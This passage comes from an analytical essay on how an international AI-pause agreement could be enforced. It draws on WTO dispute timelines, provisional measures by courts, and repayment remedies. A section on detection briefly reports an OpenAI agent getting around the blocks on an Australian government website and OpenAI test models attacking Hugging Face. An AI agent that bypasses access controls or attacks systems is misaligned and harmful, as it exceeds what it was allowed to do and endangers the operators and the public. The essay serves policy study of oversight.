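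Under WTO rules the leader could file a complaint in month 15, the day it discovered the breach. A determined respondent could then delay retaliation for roughly 58 months, until month 73, which is about three years after the pause ends and more than four years after the violator catches up. Even if everyone met every treaty deadline, retaliation would start around month 50. In 2016–2018 it took about seven months to go from a complaint to an appointed panel, so the violator would probably catch up before anyone had begun to hear the case.

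A conditional sanction also needs a continuing breach, and by month 73 there would be none, because the obligation to pause would have expired in month 36. A longer pause would barely help. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, and a WTO-style case filed on its first day would finish about two months before the pause ended.

The sanction must also start early enough for the violator to react to it. If the violator reacted as quickly as the United States did in the steel case, within 24 days of the final ruling, the sanction would have to begin within about 4.8 months of discovery. It would probably need to begin much sooner, because a government close to a major military or scientific advantage has more reason to hold out than one protecting steelmakers.

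Even the leader's right to leave the agreement could come with a delay. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a withdrawing country give four months' notice. Finke based this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months, and had in mind an outsider that suddenly began to build one. If the notice period also applied after a breach, the leader could resume its own development with 1.6 months to spare in the month-12 case, but too late for a breach in month 24.

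### How quickly anyone would notice

Two incidents in 2026 show how much the time to discovery can vary, though neither involved a government hiding a breach. One began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got around the blocks on an Australian government health statistics website. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company learned of this during a review in August. It wrote to the agency on 10 September, using a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to tell the national cyber security centre. OpenAI therefore took at least six weeks to discover the incident and at least ten more days to tell anyone in the government. It said it had found no evidence that the AI agent reached patient records.

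The other incident was much shorter. On 11 July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and that OpenAI confirmed its models were responsible about ten days after the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.

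Hugging Face noticed quickly because the attack was on its own systems. A forbidden training run would take place inside the violator's buildings and harm nobody at first, so the Australian incident is probably the better comparison. Its 84-day delay is close to the three months assumed for the month-12 breach. A treaty violation may take even longer to detect, because OpenAI found the intrusion in a review and reported it, which a cheating government would not do.

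Detecting a breach is also only part of the delay. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. It treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically and preparing timely countermeasures as separate tasks. A country that detected unusual power use at a foreign data centre would still have to decide whether it had found a forbidden run or a harmless one, and then persuade its allies.

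Gan's figures imply that detection would take longer than three months. The most monitoring that both of his countries would pay for produces a discovery every 18 months on average, which gives about a 15 per cent chance of one within three months. To bring the average down to three months, each country would have to spend six times what it gains from the agreement. So the month-12 case assumes either lucky early detection or much cheaper monitoring than Gan does.

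Cheaper monitoring is possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that would produce verifiable records of what each chip had done. If these worked, and no large stock of chips lacked them, the other parties could learn of a breach almost at once. Barnett adds that few researchers can currently advance the most capable systems, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them secretly. But even instant detection would give the leader only 8.61 months in the month-12 case, which would help a faster procedure a great deal but would hardly help the WTO's.

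### When the violator can no longer be punished

The deterrence condition for trade, *d*<sup>L</sup> ≥ *g*/(*g* + *s*), rests on the assumption that the sanction will hurt as much in year *L* as on the first day. That is reasonable for a steel tariff, since protecting steel mills does not make a country immune to retaliation, but a decisive AI capability might.

Suppose that when the sanction begins, the violator has become strong enough to shrug off part of it, and only a share *f* still hurts. The condition becomes

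*d*<sup>L</sup> ≥ *g*/(*f*(*g* + *s*))

This condition has the same form as the one for a violator that might escape the sanction altogether, with *f* in place of the probability *p*. If the delay is 58 months and the sanction would leave the violator worse off by ten times its yearly gain, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the sanction deters only if at least 15 per cent of it still hurts. With a discount factor of 0.7, at least 51 per cent must still hurt. As *f* approaches zero, the sanction needed to deter grows without limit. The violator's gain may well grow at the same time, which would make deterrence even harder.

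The parties could try to solve this by having every government promise in advance to accept its punishment. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such promises fail when power shifts quickly. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong would like to avoid war by promising its rival concessions over several years. Once it is strong, though, it will do better by breaking the promise and bargaining again. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even though war would leave both with less to divide. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes the rising state's guarantee as worthless once that state is dominant, and says both sides know this.

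In Powell's simplest case, with very patient states, the declining state prefers war if Δ(1 − *c*) > *c*, where Δ is the coming increase in its rival's chance of winning a war and *c* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make it prefer war.

The duty to accept WTO retaliation is a promise of this kind, since it falls due years after the breach. A violator that expects to be dominant by then has little reason to fear retaliation. Because the other parties know this, a slow remedy could make them more dangerous. If an AI agreement copied the WTO's ban on early retaliation, the leader in the month-12 case would have to wait while its rival caught up or break the agreement itself, perhaps by force. Barnett thinks that in extreme cases governments might need military force to stop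 a forbidden programme, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using it. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably follow through.

Gan's pause differs from the cases Powell studies in one important way. During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the follower becomes able to close it faster. A leader that judged its safety by the visible gap would not see the shift coming.

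### Whether a decisive lead would appear

This matters much less if no lead in AI can be decisive, and Gan's simulation gives that view some support. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position when the follower passes it during the pause, but says that the simulation doesn't establish this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower does pass it. The leader still reaches the model's end point first, in month 39.6, with an AI system better than human scientists in every field. By the time the leader restarts, its computing power has doubled six times. The follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan writes that this breakout would not be decisive if a decisive breakout means arriving first.

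His figures therefore apply only where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it for a cyberattack or a military advance before its rival recovered. In the month-12 case the violator would be ahead for at least 15 months if the leader did nothing. Whether that is long enough to do lasting damage depends on weapons, economies and politics, and cannot be determined from a model of research speed.

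Aarne and Petrie doubted in April 2025 that a violator could win in the time available to it. If monitoring were close to real time, they argued, the other side could abandon the agreement as soon as it detected a breach, so a decisive move would have to succeed within perhaps hours. In a simple calculation, they also suppose that a government values winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that cheating first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning. They conclude that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

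The margin is small, however. If losing the race and a catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the existing balance, so the agreement holds only if governments regard a catastrophe as worse than losing. Even then, a slow response would undermine the agreement by raising the violator's chance of winning. If that chance rose from 75 to 85 per cent, cheating would be worth about 1.15 times the balance.

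Rivals also tend to catch up. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of China's, and the United States still has to bargain with China despite that lead. But a seven-month lead could come to matter much more. In Gan's model, progress at full speed accelerates so sharply that the second half of the capability range takes only the last 3 of 18 months. When the leader finished, a country six months behind would not yet be halfway.

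Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. As long as each concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight, and one gives up territory a little at a time. War breaks out when a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in power. Powell shows that under more realistic assumptions about the cost of war, the jump has to be fairly large to cause war. If AI capabilities increase power in small steps, the other parties to an agreement would have time to adjust, though they might still lose a great deal by the end. A sudden jump would not give them that time.

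Progress may also be slower than Gan assumes. He cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project for the time between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses the best human experts. The medians run from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. When Gan lengthened this period from 18 to 36 months in his calculation, the last month in which the agreement could survive moved only from 18.9 to 19.1. This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because he kept the follower's 12-month catch-up time fixed in both versions and so could hardly have found that slower progress gives the leader more time.

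The WTO's procedure would finish before the violator caught up only if a breach discovered after three months took more than 61 months to succeed. That is seven times Gan's figure for month 12. If catch-up times lengthened in proportion to the whole period, the slowest forecast would allow enough time, but the medians would fall far short.

If the doubters are right, a forbidden model brings a head start that rivals later erase, and sanctions can still hurt the violator. The delay before sanctions arrive then matters less. Suppose the violator receives its whole gain at the start and faces a lasting sanction 58 months later. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a yearly loss of about one-sixth of the gain would deter it. For an impatient government, with a factor of 0.7, the yearly loss would have to be about 1.7 times the gain.

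Large trading partners could probably impose the smaller of these sanctions on each other. But the sanction would have to stay in place after the head start had disappeared, and under WTO rules a violator could avoid it by stalling until the fourth year of the case and then shutting down its programme.

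## Shortening the procedure

In the month-12 breach, the leader complains in month 15 and the violator catches up about 170 days later. A faster procedure would have to produce a sanction early enough in those 170 days for the violator to react. WTO law already has some faster routes, scholars and governments have proposed others, and a few courts outside the trade system can act within weeks.

### Faster tracks inside WTO law

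The DSU has an accelerated track for urgent cases. Under Article 4.8, a complainant can request a panel 20 days after asking for consultations, instead of the usual 60. Under Article 12.8, the panel should aim to report within three months instead of six. The treaty gives perishable goods as an example of urgency, but it does not define the term or name anyone to decide whether a case qualifies. Raghu Ram describes the duty to accelerate as a "best endeavour clause", meaning that panels must try but face no consequence if they fail.

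If everyone treated the forbidden training programme as urgent and met every deadline, the complainant would wait 20 days for consultations, up to 30 for the appointment of the panel's members and three months for the report. That is about 140 days, plus the wait for the Dispute Settlement Body to set up the panel. But appointing the members took 99 days on average in 2015–2018, which would move the report to about day 209, after the violator had caught up. The report would not bring any sanction, and the losing state would still get its compliance period, even in an urgent case.

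Panels would probably miss the three-month target anyway. Even in the WTO's first five years, when panels were quickest, they took an average of 93 days longer than the ordinary six months. The WTO's agreement on government procurement once had a faster timetable, with panels expected to try to report within four months, or seven at the latest. Raghu Ram thinks the negotiators wanted a ruling before the government had finished awarding the contract. Governments used the timetable in only one dispute, and they dropped it when they revised the agreement in 2012.

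The agreement on subsidies has the strictest deadlines. Article 4 covers subsidies that the agreement bans outright, such as those that depend on exports. It requires the panel to circulate its report within 90 days of its appointment and halves most other DSU deadlines. On paper, a complainant could have a report after about 135 days and the result of an appeal after about 165. Panels have often given the losing state 90 days to withdraw the subsidy, so retaliation could begin after about 255 days.

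Panels have followed these deadlines in only a few disputes. Raghu Ram names one about Canadian aircraft and one about American tax incentives for aircraft makers. Other panels, including one on Brazilian taxes, seem to have ignored them, and he could not find out why. Auld, Del Savio and Feris (2024) conclude in *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* that subsidy disputes are handled much like any others. They examine whether WTO members can enforce the 2022 agreement that bans certain fishing subsidies. That agreement relies on the same fast track.

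Still, the subsidy track has a better trigger than the urgency rule. A complainant only has to allege a banned type of subsidy, so nobody has to argue over whether the case is urgent. An AI agreement could likewise fast-track any complaint alleging a training run above the limit.

Under both tracks, a wrong decision does little harm because the accused state does not have to change anything until the ruling is final. The main risk is that hurried panels make more mistakes, which makes the appeal more important.

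Some WTO members have replaced the missing Appellate Body with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. A member that loses before a panel can appeal to three arbitrators, who have 90 days to decide. The first award took 76 days in 2022, in a dispute between the European Union and Colombia over duties on frozen fries. The second took 90 days in 2025, in a European complaint about Chinese court orders in patent cases. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) shows that governments also responded to panel rulings in 2020–2022 by appealing "into the void", to an Appellate Body that could not hear the case, or by not appealing.

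Shortening each of the two appeals from 257 days, the 2016–2018 average, to 90 days would cut about 11 months from the 81-month case calculated earlier. More importantly, the losing state could no longer block a ruling by appealing it. China and the European Union have joined the arrangement, but the United States has not. An AI agreement that included the United States would need to create its own appeal court or allow no appeals.

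### Retaliating earlier

Brewster suggests a modest change to the order of the later stages. Arbitrators would set the level of retaliation while the compliance panel was still working, and retaliation could begin as soon as the arbitrators finished. If the compliance panel then found that the losing state had complied, the retaliation would end, and that state would have faced some months of undeserved tariffs.

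With the 2005–2009 averages and 60 days for the arbitration, retaliation would start after about 44 months. Brewster thought the Appellate Body could make this change by interpreting the treaty, without an amendment. The Appellate Body had settled a similar question in 2008, when it let the United States and Canada keep retaliating over a European ban on hormone-treated beef while a panel reviewed Europe's new rules. It has since stopped working, so it can no longer make the change.

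Mexico proposed a larger change in the WTO's *Negotiations on Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2002). By Mexico's count, cases that reached a compliance review took an average of 1,067 days from the establishment of the first panel to the adoption of the compliance report. It estimated that complainants lost close to US$370 million per case while they waited. (Mexico left out one very large tax dispute, which would have raised the figure to more than US$2 billion.)

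Mexico wanted the original panel to calculate the harm as well as rule on the breach. The complainant could then retaliate as soon as members adopted the ruling, without a compliance period or a second arbitration. Mexico expected this to bring quicker compliance and more settlements, because both governments would know early how much the case was worth.

Mexico's plan would remove the compliance period and the compliance review, which together account for about 31 of the 58 months. Retaliation would start after about 27 months, still nearly two years too late for the month-12 breach. The plan would also leave a state that had misread the rule in good faith no time to change its laws. This objection is minor for an AI agreement, since a state can halt a training run in a day.

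### Ordering a halt before the ruling

The remaining proposals would let a panel issue an order before deciding the case. Courts call such an order a provisional measure or a preliminary injunction. Brewster points out that the WTO's agreement on intellectual property already requires members to make these injunctions available in their own courts, but WTO panels cannot issue them.

Under Brewster's proposal, the complainant would ask for an injunction at the start of the panel's work. The panel would grant it if the complainant was likely to win and stood to lose more from waiting than the respondent would lose from suspending its policy. The order would take effect by reverse consensus, and the respondent would have a reasonable time to obey. If it refused, the complainant could retaliate while the case continued.

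The panel could scale the retaliation to the complainant's chance of winning. If B's steel mills were losing US$100 million a year and the panel thought B had a 70 per cent chance of winning, it might allow retaliation of US$70 million a year. The sanction would still be conditional, because the respondent could avoid it by suspending the tariff while continuing to defend it in court.

Brewster prefers this to making violators pay for past harm because it puts pressure on the ministers now in office. She also thinks an early opinion from the panel would help governments settle, since ministers could tell their supporters that they would probably lose. The main drawback is that a government might have to suspend a lawful policy. She considers this drawback limited because the WTO can only make a policy more expensive to keep, and cannot suspend it itself.

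Domestic courts usually require a party seeking an injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Brewster thinks a bond would fit badly in a system where governments do not pay each other damages. A losing complainant could instead offer the respondent trade concessions for a period equal to the injunction's length.

Mexico's more detailed version would require the complainant to show that the measure was causing or threatening damage that would be difficult to repair. The draft treaty text, in the WTO's *Amendments to the Understanding on Rules and Procedures* (2003), requires the panel to decide on this at its first substantive meeting with the parties. In exceptional circumstances it would ask the respondent to stop the damage. If the respondent did not do so within 30 days, the panel would authorise the complainant to act and set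 a limit on how much trade its action could affect. Unlike Brewster's injunction, the authorisation would not need to go to the Dispute Settlement Body. If the complainant's measures later proved excessive, Mexico thought the respondent should receive compensation.

Mexico also drafted a timetable that allows 6 to 11 weeks for the first written arguments and the first meeting, 2 to 3 weeks for rebuttals, and then the 30 days. The complainant could therefore act 86 to 128 days after the panel began its work. If the parties also used the urgent track and the panelists took up their posts within 30 days, the earliest date would be about 136 days after the complaint. In the month-12 case that would be just in time, since the violator would have about ten days to spare if it reacted as quickly as the United States did in the steel dispute.

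At the actual pace of 2016–2018, however, the panel would not have had its members until day 210, after the violator had caught up. Brewster's injunction has the same problem, since only a panel can issue it.

Auld and colleagues discuss this difficulty in fisheries, where a fish stock may not recover from a subsidy that runs for years. They propose letting a panel temporarily halt a subsidy if it sees *prima facie* evidence of irreversible harm, that is, evidence strong enough to stand unless rebutted. But they concede that a complainant could not make an urgent application as it could in a national court, because the WTO has no standing panel to receive it.

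An AI agreement could appoint its panel in advance and let governments skip consultations. Mexico's timetable would then produce a sanction within about 86 days. That would leave nearly three months to spare in the month-12 case but be a few days too late for a breach that began in month 24.

Auld and colleagues also discuss saving time by putting technical findings beyond a panel's review. Canada suggested in 2019 that WTO panels should perhaps not review whether a fish stock was overfished. Under the WTO's anti-dumping rules, panels must already accept a national authority's findings of fact if the authority reached them properly and without bias. An AI agreement could similarly treat the inspectors' measurement of how much computing a site had done as settled, leaving the panel to decide only whether the total exceeded the limit.

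They also consider penalties for delay, such as counting the compliance period when setting the level of retaliation. Governments have suggested barring slow states from chairing WTO bodies or using the members' website. Losing access to a website would hardly matter to a government racing for a decisive AI capability. None of these ideas is close to adoption, and the wider talks on reforming dispute settlement had little momentum when Auld and colleagues wrote in 2024.

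### Courts and agencies that act within weeks

A permanent court already has judges when a dispute begins, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to appoint them. The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed are plausible, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Ukraine asked for an order on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion. On 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them.

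The Court had acted even faster in 1999, when Germany tried to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Germany applied on the evening of 2 March, and the Court ordered a stay the next day. Arizona executed him the same day anyway. Two years later the Court ruled that its provisional orders are legally binding and that the United States had breached this one.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a solution to the problem of the missing panel. If two states have agreed to arbitrate but the arbitrators are not yet in place, the Tribunal can order provisional measures. In July 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna, a badly depleted species. The Tribunal could not settle the scientific dispute about the stock, but 28 days later it ordered Japan to stop unless the other two states agreed to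 the fishing or the catch counted against Japan's quota. In August 2000 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order. Japan had lost a year of experimental fishing over a case that the arbitrators could not hear, but that was a fairly small loss compared with the risk to a stock that might not have recovered.

The same tribunal took 32 days in 2013 to order Russia to release the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship, once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million. Russia took no part in the case. It freed the crew under an amnesty and kept the ship until the following year. So bonds can work between governments, despite Brewster's doubts about the WTO, but they don't make an unwilling state obey.

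The rapid response labour mechanism in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada allows quick action against individual factories accused of denying workers the right to organise. When the United States asks Mexico to review a factory, it can immediately delay the final settlement of customs accounts on the factory's goods. The goods still cross the border, but the importer doesn't know what duty it will owe. In the first case, in May 2021, the United States did this with trucks from a General Motors plant in Silao, and the two governments closed the case about four months later. The first panel, on a mine in San Martín, took longer. About eight months after the American request, it ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

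The complaining government decides when to delay settling the importer's customs accounts, so the measure takes effect on the first day. A wrong decision causes the importer only uncertainty, because its accounts are settled normally if the complaint fails. This would be a useful model for handling suspicious shipments of AI chips, but it would be much too weak to stop a state that is already near the end of a forbidden training run.

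Competition authorities can also order companies to suspend conduct before a final decision. To do so, the European Commission needs *prima facie* evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In a recent dispute over AI, authorities acted within months. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would keep rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp from January 2026. Italy's competition authority began considering interim measures in November and ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures too. These authorities already had jurisdiction over Meta and could fine it, but nobody has such power over a large state.

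The table applies these times to the month-12 breach. The violator draws level between months 20 and 21.

| Route | Time from complaint to first sanction or order | Month reached |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent WTO case, all deadlines met | About 31 months | 46 |
| Subsidy fast track, all deadlines met | About 8 months | 23 |
| Interim appeals, other stages at the 2015–2018 pace | About 70 months | 85 |
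| Retaliation alongside the compliance review | About 44 months | 59 |
| Retaliation when members adopt the ruling | About 27 months | 42 |
| Mexico's provisional measures, all deadlines met | About 4.5 months | 19 to 20 |
| Mexico's provisional measures, panel appointed at the 2016–2018 pace | About 10 to 11 months | 25 to 26 |
| Mexico's provisional measures, standing panel and no consultations | About 3 months | 18 |
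| International Court of Justice, the two orders above | 1 to 18 days | 15 to 16 |
| Law of the Sea tribunal, the two orders above | 28 to 32 days | 16 |

Only provisional measures arrive in time. But the four fastest orders in the table were not backed by sanctions, and states ignored three of them. Mexico's proposal would add a sanction, though in the best case under the existing panel system it would begin about a month before the violator caught up, and a government that close to finishing might well accept a month of tariffs.

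### How sure a panel should be before it orders a halt

A panel that acts early will sometimes halt an innocent state. Brewster borrows her test for this from American injunction law, where a federal appeals court set it out in 1986. Let *p* be the probability that the breach is real, *H* the harm that a halt would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of a halt if it isn't. The panel should order the halt if

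*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If a wrongful halt would do as much harm as the breach, the panel should be more than 50 per cent sure of a breach before ordering a halt. If the breach would do three times as much harm, 25 per cent is enough, and if it would do nine times as much, 10 per cent is enough.

*H* should include only the harm that a later ruling could not repair. Suppose a breach does ten times as much harm as a wrongful halt. If a final ruling could repair 95 per cent of that harm, then *H* is half of *C*, and the panel should be at least 67 per cent sure. If nothing could be repaired, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. Brewster would presume that every trade violation causes irreparable harm, because companies leave markets and the WTO never compensates them. In an AI agreement it would make more sense to reserve that presumption for breaches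 that are hard to undo, such as a forbidden training run, and to make the complainant prove irreparable harm in a dispute over late reports.

The cost of a wrongful halt depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the harm from a real breach equals the cost of stopping a lawful data centre for 20 months. A one-month halt would be justified if the panel was about 5 per cent sure of a breach. If the halt had to last 24.9 months, the average time that panels and appeals took in 2005–2009, the panel would need to be about 55 per cent sure. Early halts are therefore much easier to justify when a final ruling follows quickly, and negotiators who added provisional measures to a slow procedure would lose much of the benefit.

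Guilty states are also less likely to obey an order to halt. If every innocent state obeyed but only one guilty state in five did, such orders would prevent only a fifth of the harm while still imposing their full burden on the innocent. If the harm were nine times the burden of halting, the probability of guilt needed to justify an order would rise from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act on weak evidence only if the order can be enforced against a state that wants to continue.

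A low threshold also risks wrongful halts and abuse. If a panel halted every programme that it thought 10 per cent likely to be illegal, about nine in ten halts would be wrongful. A government could file weak complaints to slow down a rival, and the states it targeted might leave the agreement. To compensate for wrongful halts, the parties to an AI agreement could require the complainant to post a bond, or to give up some of its own computing allowance for as long as the halt had lasted. This would discourage frivolous complaints, but also some honest ones from smaller states that could not absorb the loss if they were wrong.

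The opposite error is failing to halt a real breach. Brewster isn't very worried about it, because a complainant denied an injunction is no worse off than under the present system. That is reasonable for trade, where the complainant can still win the case and have the tariff removed, but after a breakout, winning the case might achieve nothing.

Much of the difficulty comes from weak evidence. A tariff is a published law, so a trade panel can usually see at its first meeting what the respondent has done and only has to judge whether it was legal. A panel judging a secret training run might have only satellite images and an intelligence report. Under Article 13 of the DSU, it could ask the accused government for information but could not compel an answer.

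The same formula supports ordering an inspection first. A two-day visit is a small burden on an innocent state, so if a missed breach would do 99 times as much harm, a panel would be justified in ordering the visit when the probability of a breach was only 1 per cent. If inspectors found nothing, the case would end within days. A refusal would be strong evidence of a breach, perhaps enough to justify a halt.

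## Making a violator answer for the past

A sanction imposed too late to stop a breach might still deter breaches if it took back what the violator had gained in the meantime. WTO adjudicators have clearly ordered this only once, in a dispute over car-seat leather.

### Australia's leather subsidy

In 1997 and 1998 the Australian government gave A$30 million to Howe and Company, the country's only exporter of automotive leather. Howe promised to do its best to meet sales targets that ran until June 2000. A WTO panel decided that these were in effect export targets, and the WTO's subsidies agreement bans payments that depend on exports. In June 1999 WTO members adopted the ruling, which gave Australia 90 days to "withdraw the subsidy".

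On the last of those days, Howe repaid A$8.065 million, and the government lent Howe's parent company A$13.65 million on easier terms than a bank would have offered. The United States, which had brought the case, asked the panel to decide whether Australia had complied.

*Australia* (2000), the WTO panel's report, records that both sides accepted that Howe need return only the future portion of the grant, though they differed on how to calculate it. Australia spread the money over the period of the sales targets and found that A$8.065 million fell after its deadline. The United States spread it over the working life of Howe's equipment, which put A$26.3 million after the ruling. Neither government asked for repayment of the full A$30 million, and both told the panel that it should not consider full repayment.

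The panel considered it anyway. It reasoned that repaying any money already spent is retrospective, however the sum is divided. To "withdraw" a payment can mean to take it back, and if the word meant only a change in future conduct, it would add nothing to the ordinary WTO instruction to conform. A government that had paid out a banned subsidy before the ruling would then receive "full absolution". The panel therefore held that Howe had to return all A$30 million. It refused to add interest because it did not think the negotiators meant the remedy to compensate anyone or restore the earlier position.

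It also found that Howe had in effect repaid nothing. The new loan covered the A$8.065 million and left about A$5.6 million over, which the parent company could invest at an ordinary rate until it had enough to pay off the loan.

The loan shows a weakness of repayment as a remedy against states. Howe's money went to the Australian treasury, and the American producers who had lost sales would have received none of it. Repayment hurts the subsidised company, but the government loses nothing and can hand the money back by another route. If a state ran a forbidden training programme in its own laboratories, there would be no separate company to repay it.

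### Why the order had no successors

WTO members disliked the ruling. They had widely understood that WTO remedies preserved future trading opportunities and did not redress past injury, according to Goh and Ziegler (2003) in *Retrospective Remedies in the WTO after Automotive Leather*. Mercurio (2009), in *Why compensation cannot replace trade retaliation in the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, reports that even the United States, which had won, criticised the decision. The two governments had agreed in advance not to appeal, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS126* (2013), so the Appellate Body never reviewed the reasoning.

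The United States and Australia settled in June 2000. Under their *Automotive Leather Subsidies Understanding* (2000), Howe would pay A$600,000 a year for 12 years, a total of A$7.2 million without interest. That is 24 per cent of the grant, or about half counting the 1999 repayment that the panel had disregarded. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the instalments were worth about A$4.3 million in 2000. Australia also promised not to subsidise automotive leather until 2012 and dropped its tariffs on a list of unrelated goods, including outboard motors, snow skis and kitchen waste disposers.

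Australia's trade minister, Mark Vaile, said he had worried about innocent exporters "getting caught in the cross-fire", according to Scoop's *Australia settles long running trade dispute* (2000). So the fear of ordinary retaliation seems to have influenced the outcome more than the order to repay did.

The settlement's enforcement terms were much stricter than the WTO's. Either government could begin arbitration 30 days after asking for talks. The original panel would serve again if its members were available, and it would have 90 days to decide, with no appeal. This procedure would take about four months, whereas the two governments had just spent two years in WTO litigation. If Howe missed its payments, the United States could impose sanctions worth at least three times the unpaid amount.

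Later panels could avoid the leather ruling because it rested on special words in one article of the subsidies agreement. The leather panel expressly left open whether the DSU's general rule on remedies also allowed retrospective orders. Complainants had little reason to ask for repayment, since most also subsidise their industries and might have faced the same demand. Later in 2000, a panel reviewing Canada's compliance in an aircraft dispute with Brazil did not consider repayment because the parties had not raised it. In submissions to the WTO from 2003 onwards, Australia pressed other members to settle what withdrawing a subsidy means.

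### Refunds of illegal duties

GATT panels had sometimes gone further than critics of the leather ruling remembered. Several recommended that a government refund *anti-dumping duties*, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Mercurio lists a 1985 case about New Zealand's duties on electrical transformers from Finland, and cases about American duties on stainless steel pipe from Sweden and cement from Mexico. GATT members never adopted the reports on pipe and cement, since the rules of the time still let the United States block adoption.

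The WTO removed that veto, but its panels have been more cautious. Mercurio finds that they rejected every request for refunds in anti-dumping cases, including two about Guatemalan duties on Mexican cement, but did not rule refunds out altogether.

Refunding a duty is the easiest retrospective remedy to administer. The government has a record of what it collected and from whom, and paying it back reverses the transaction almost exactly. An AI breach leaves no equivalent sum to return. The violator might have spent US$500 million on a forbidden training run, but what it gained might be an advantage that nobody has put a dollar value on.

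### Proposals to count past harm

Governments tried to change the general rule in the review of the DSU that began after the WTO's 2001 conference in Doha. Mexico's plan, which the last section discussed for its speed, would also have had arbitrators count harm from before the ruling, starting when the measure began or at an early step in the case. A respondent could then no longer gain by stalling, at least if it kept its measure to the end.

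Poorer members proposed different remedies. The African Group wanted a violator to pay injured developing countries until it withdrew its measure. The least-developed countries asked that all members be able to retaliate together when one of them won a case. Collective retaliation makes a late sanction larger but does not make it cover earlier harm. An AI agreement would also need it, because most parties could do little by themselves to punish a major power.

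The chair's draft of May 2003 left out collective retaliation and other new retaliation procedures because they had too little support. Members missed their deadline that month and another in 2004. They kept "effective compliance" on the list of topics for years afterwards but have not adopted any of these proposals.

The lawyers Marco Bronckers and Naboth van den Broek proposed payments for all types of WTO violation, according to *Financial Compensation in the WTO* (2007), a summary by the Indian research group CUTS. The injured state could choose between retaliation and a fixed annual sum, which the parties would set in advance and might adjust to the size of each economy. Payments would start no later than the end of the compliance period, but the lawyers favoured going back further, because retroactive payments would discourage stalling. The scheme would at first cover only claims by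 developing countries.

Governments had already discussed financial compensation in the GATT in 1966, when opponents said the matter was too weighty to leave to a "mere panel of experts". According to CUTS, the idea still had little support in 2007.

Mercurio thinks compensation would solve few of the problems with retaliation and might lead to more breaches. He also complains that reformers seldom say what retaliation is for. The DSU doesn't make clear whether retaliation should restore a balance, force compliance or punish. The arbitrators in a 2004 dispute over American anti-dumping payments said that a clear purpose would have avoided much of the argument.

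The worry that rich countries could buy their way out of their obligations is serious for AI. In trade, a partner may not mind much if a violator keeps its tariff and pays in full. But if an AI agreement set a price for exceeding the training limit, a rich state might treat it as a licence fee. The ban on possession suggested earlier would prevent this, because payment would not end the violation.

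Brewster considers a simpler change, which would let the complainant retaliate for all of its losses even after the violator had complied. No government seems to have proposed this exact combination. She thinks it would improve on present practice, but reports that nearly all trade scholars want retaliation to remain conditional. Members would also have to decide whether to concentrate the retaliation in one year or spread it over as many years as the breach had lasted, which she thinks would be easy to settle. The choice would matter for an AI agreement, because spreading the sanction would give the violator more time to become strong enough to ignore it.

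### Payments that states have agreed to or accepted

Several American trade agreements allow money to replace retaliation. Under the 2005 agreement between the United States and Australia, a state that has lost a case can avoid retaliation by paying a yearly *monetary assessment*. If the governments cannot agree on the amount, it is half of what the panel thinks the retaliation would be worth. The agreement caps assessments in labour and environmental cases at US$15 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The payments do not cover past harm, and no government is known to have made one. Setting the amount at half also makes paying cheaper than facing retaliation, so a designer worried about deterrence would not copy that rule.

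Under the 2006 softwood lumber agreement with Canada, the United States returned about US$4 billion of the more than US$5 billion in disputed duties it had collected on Canadian lumber since 2002. Canada accepted export charges and quotas in exchange, and the two governments sent later disputes to private arbitrators in London instead of the WTO.

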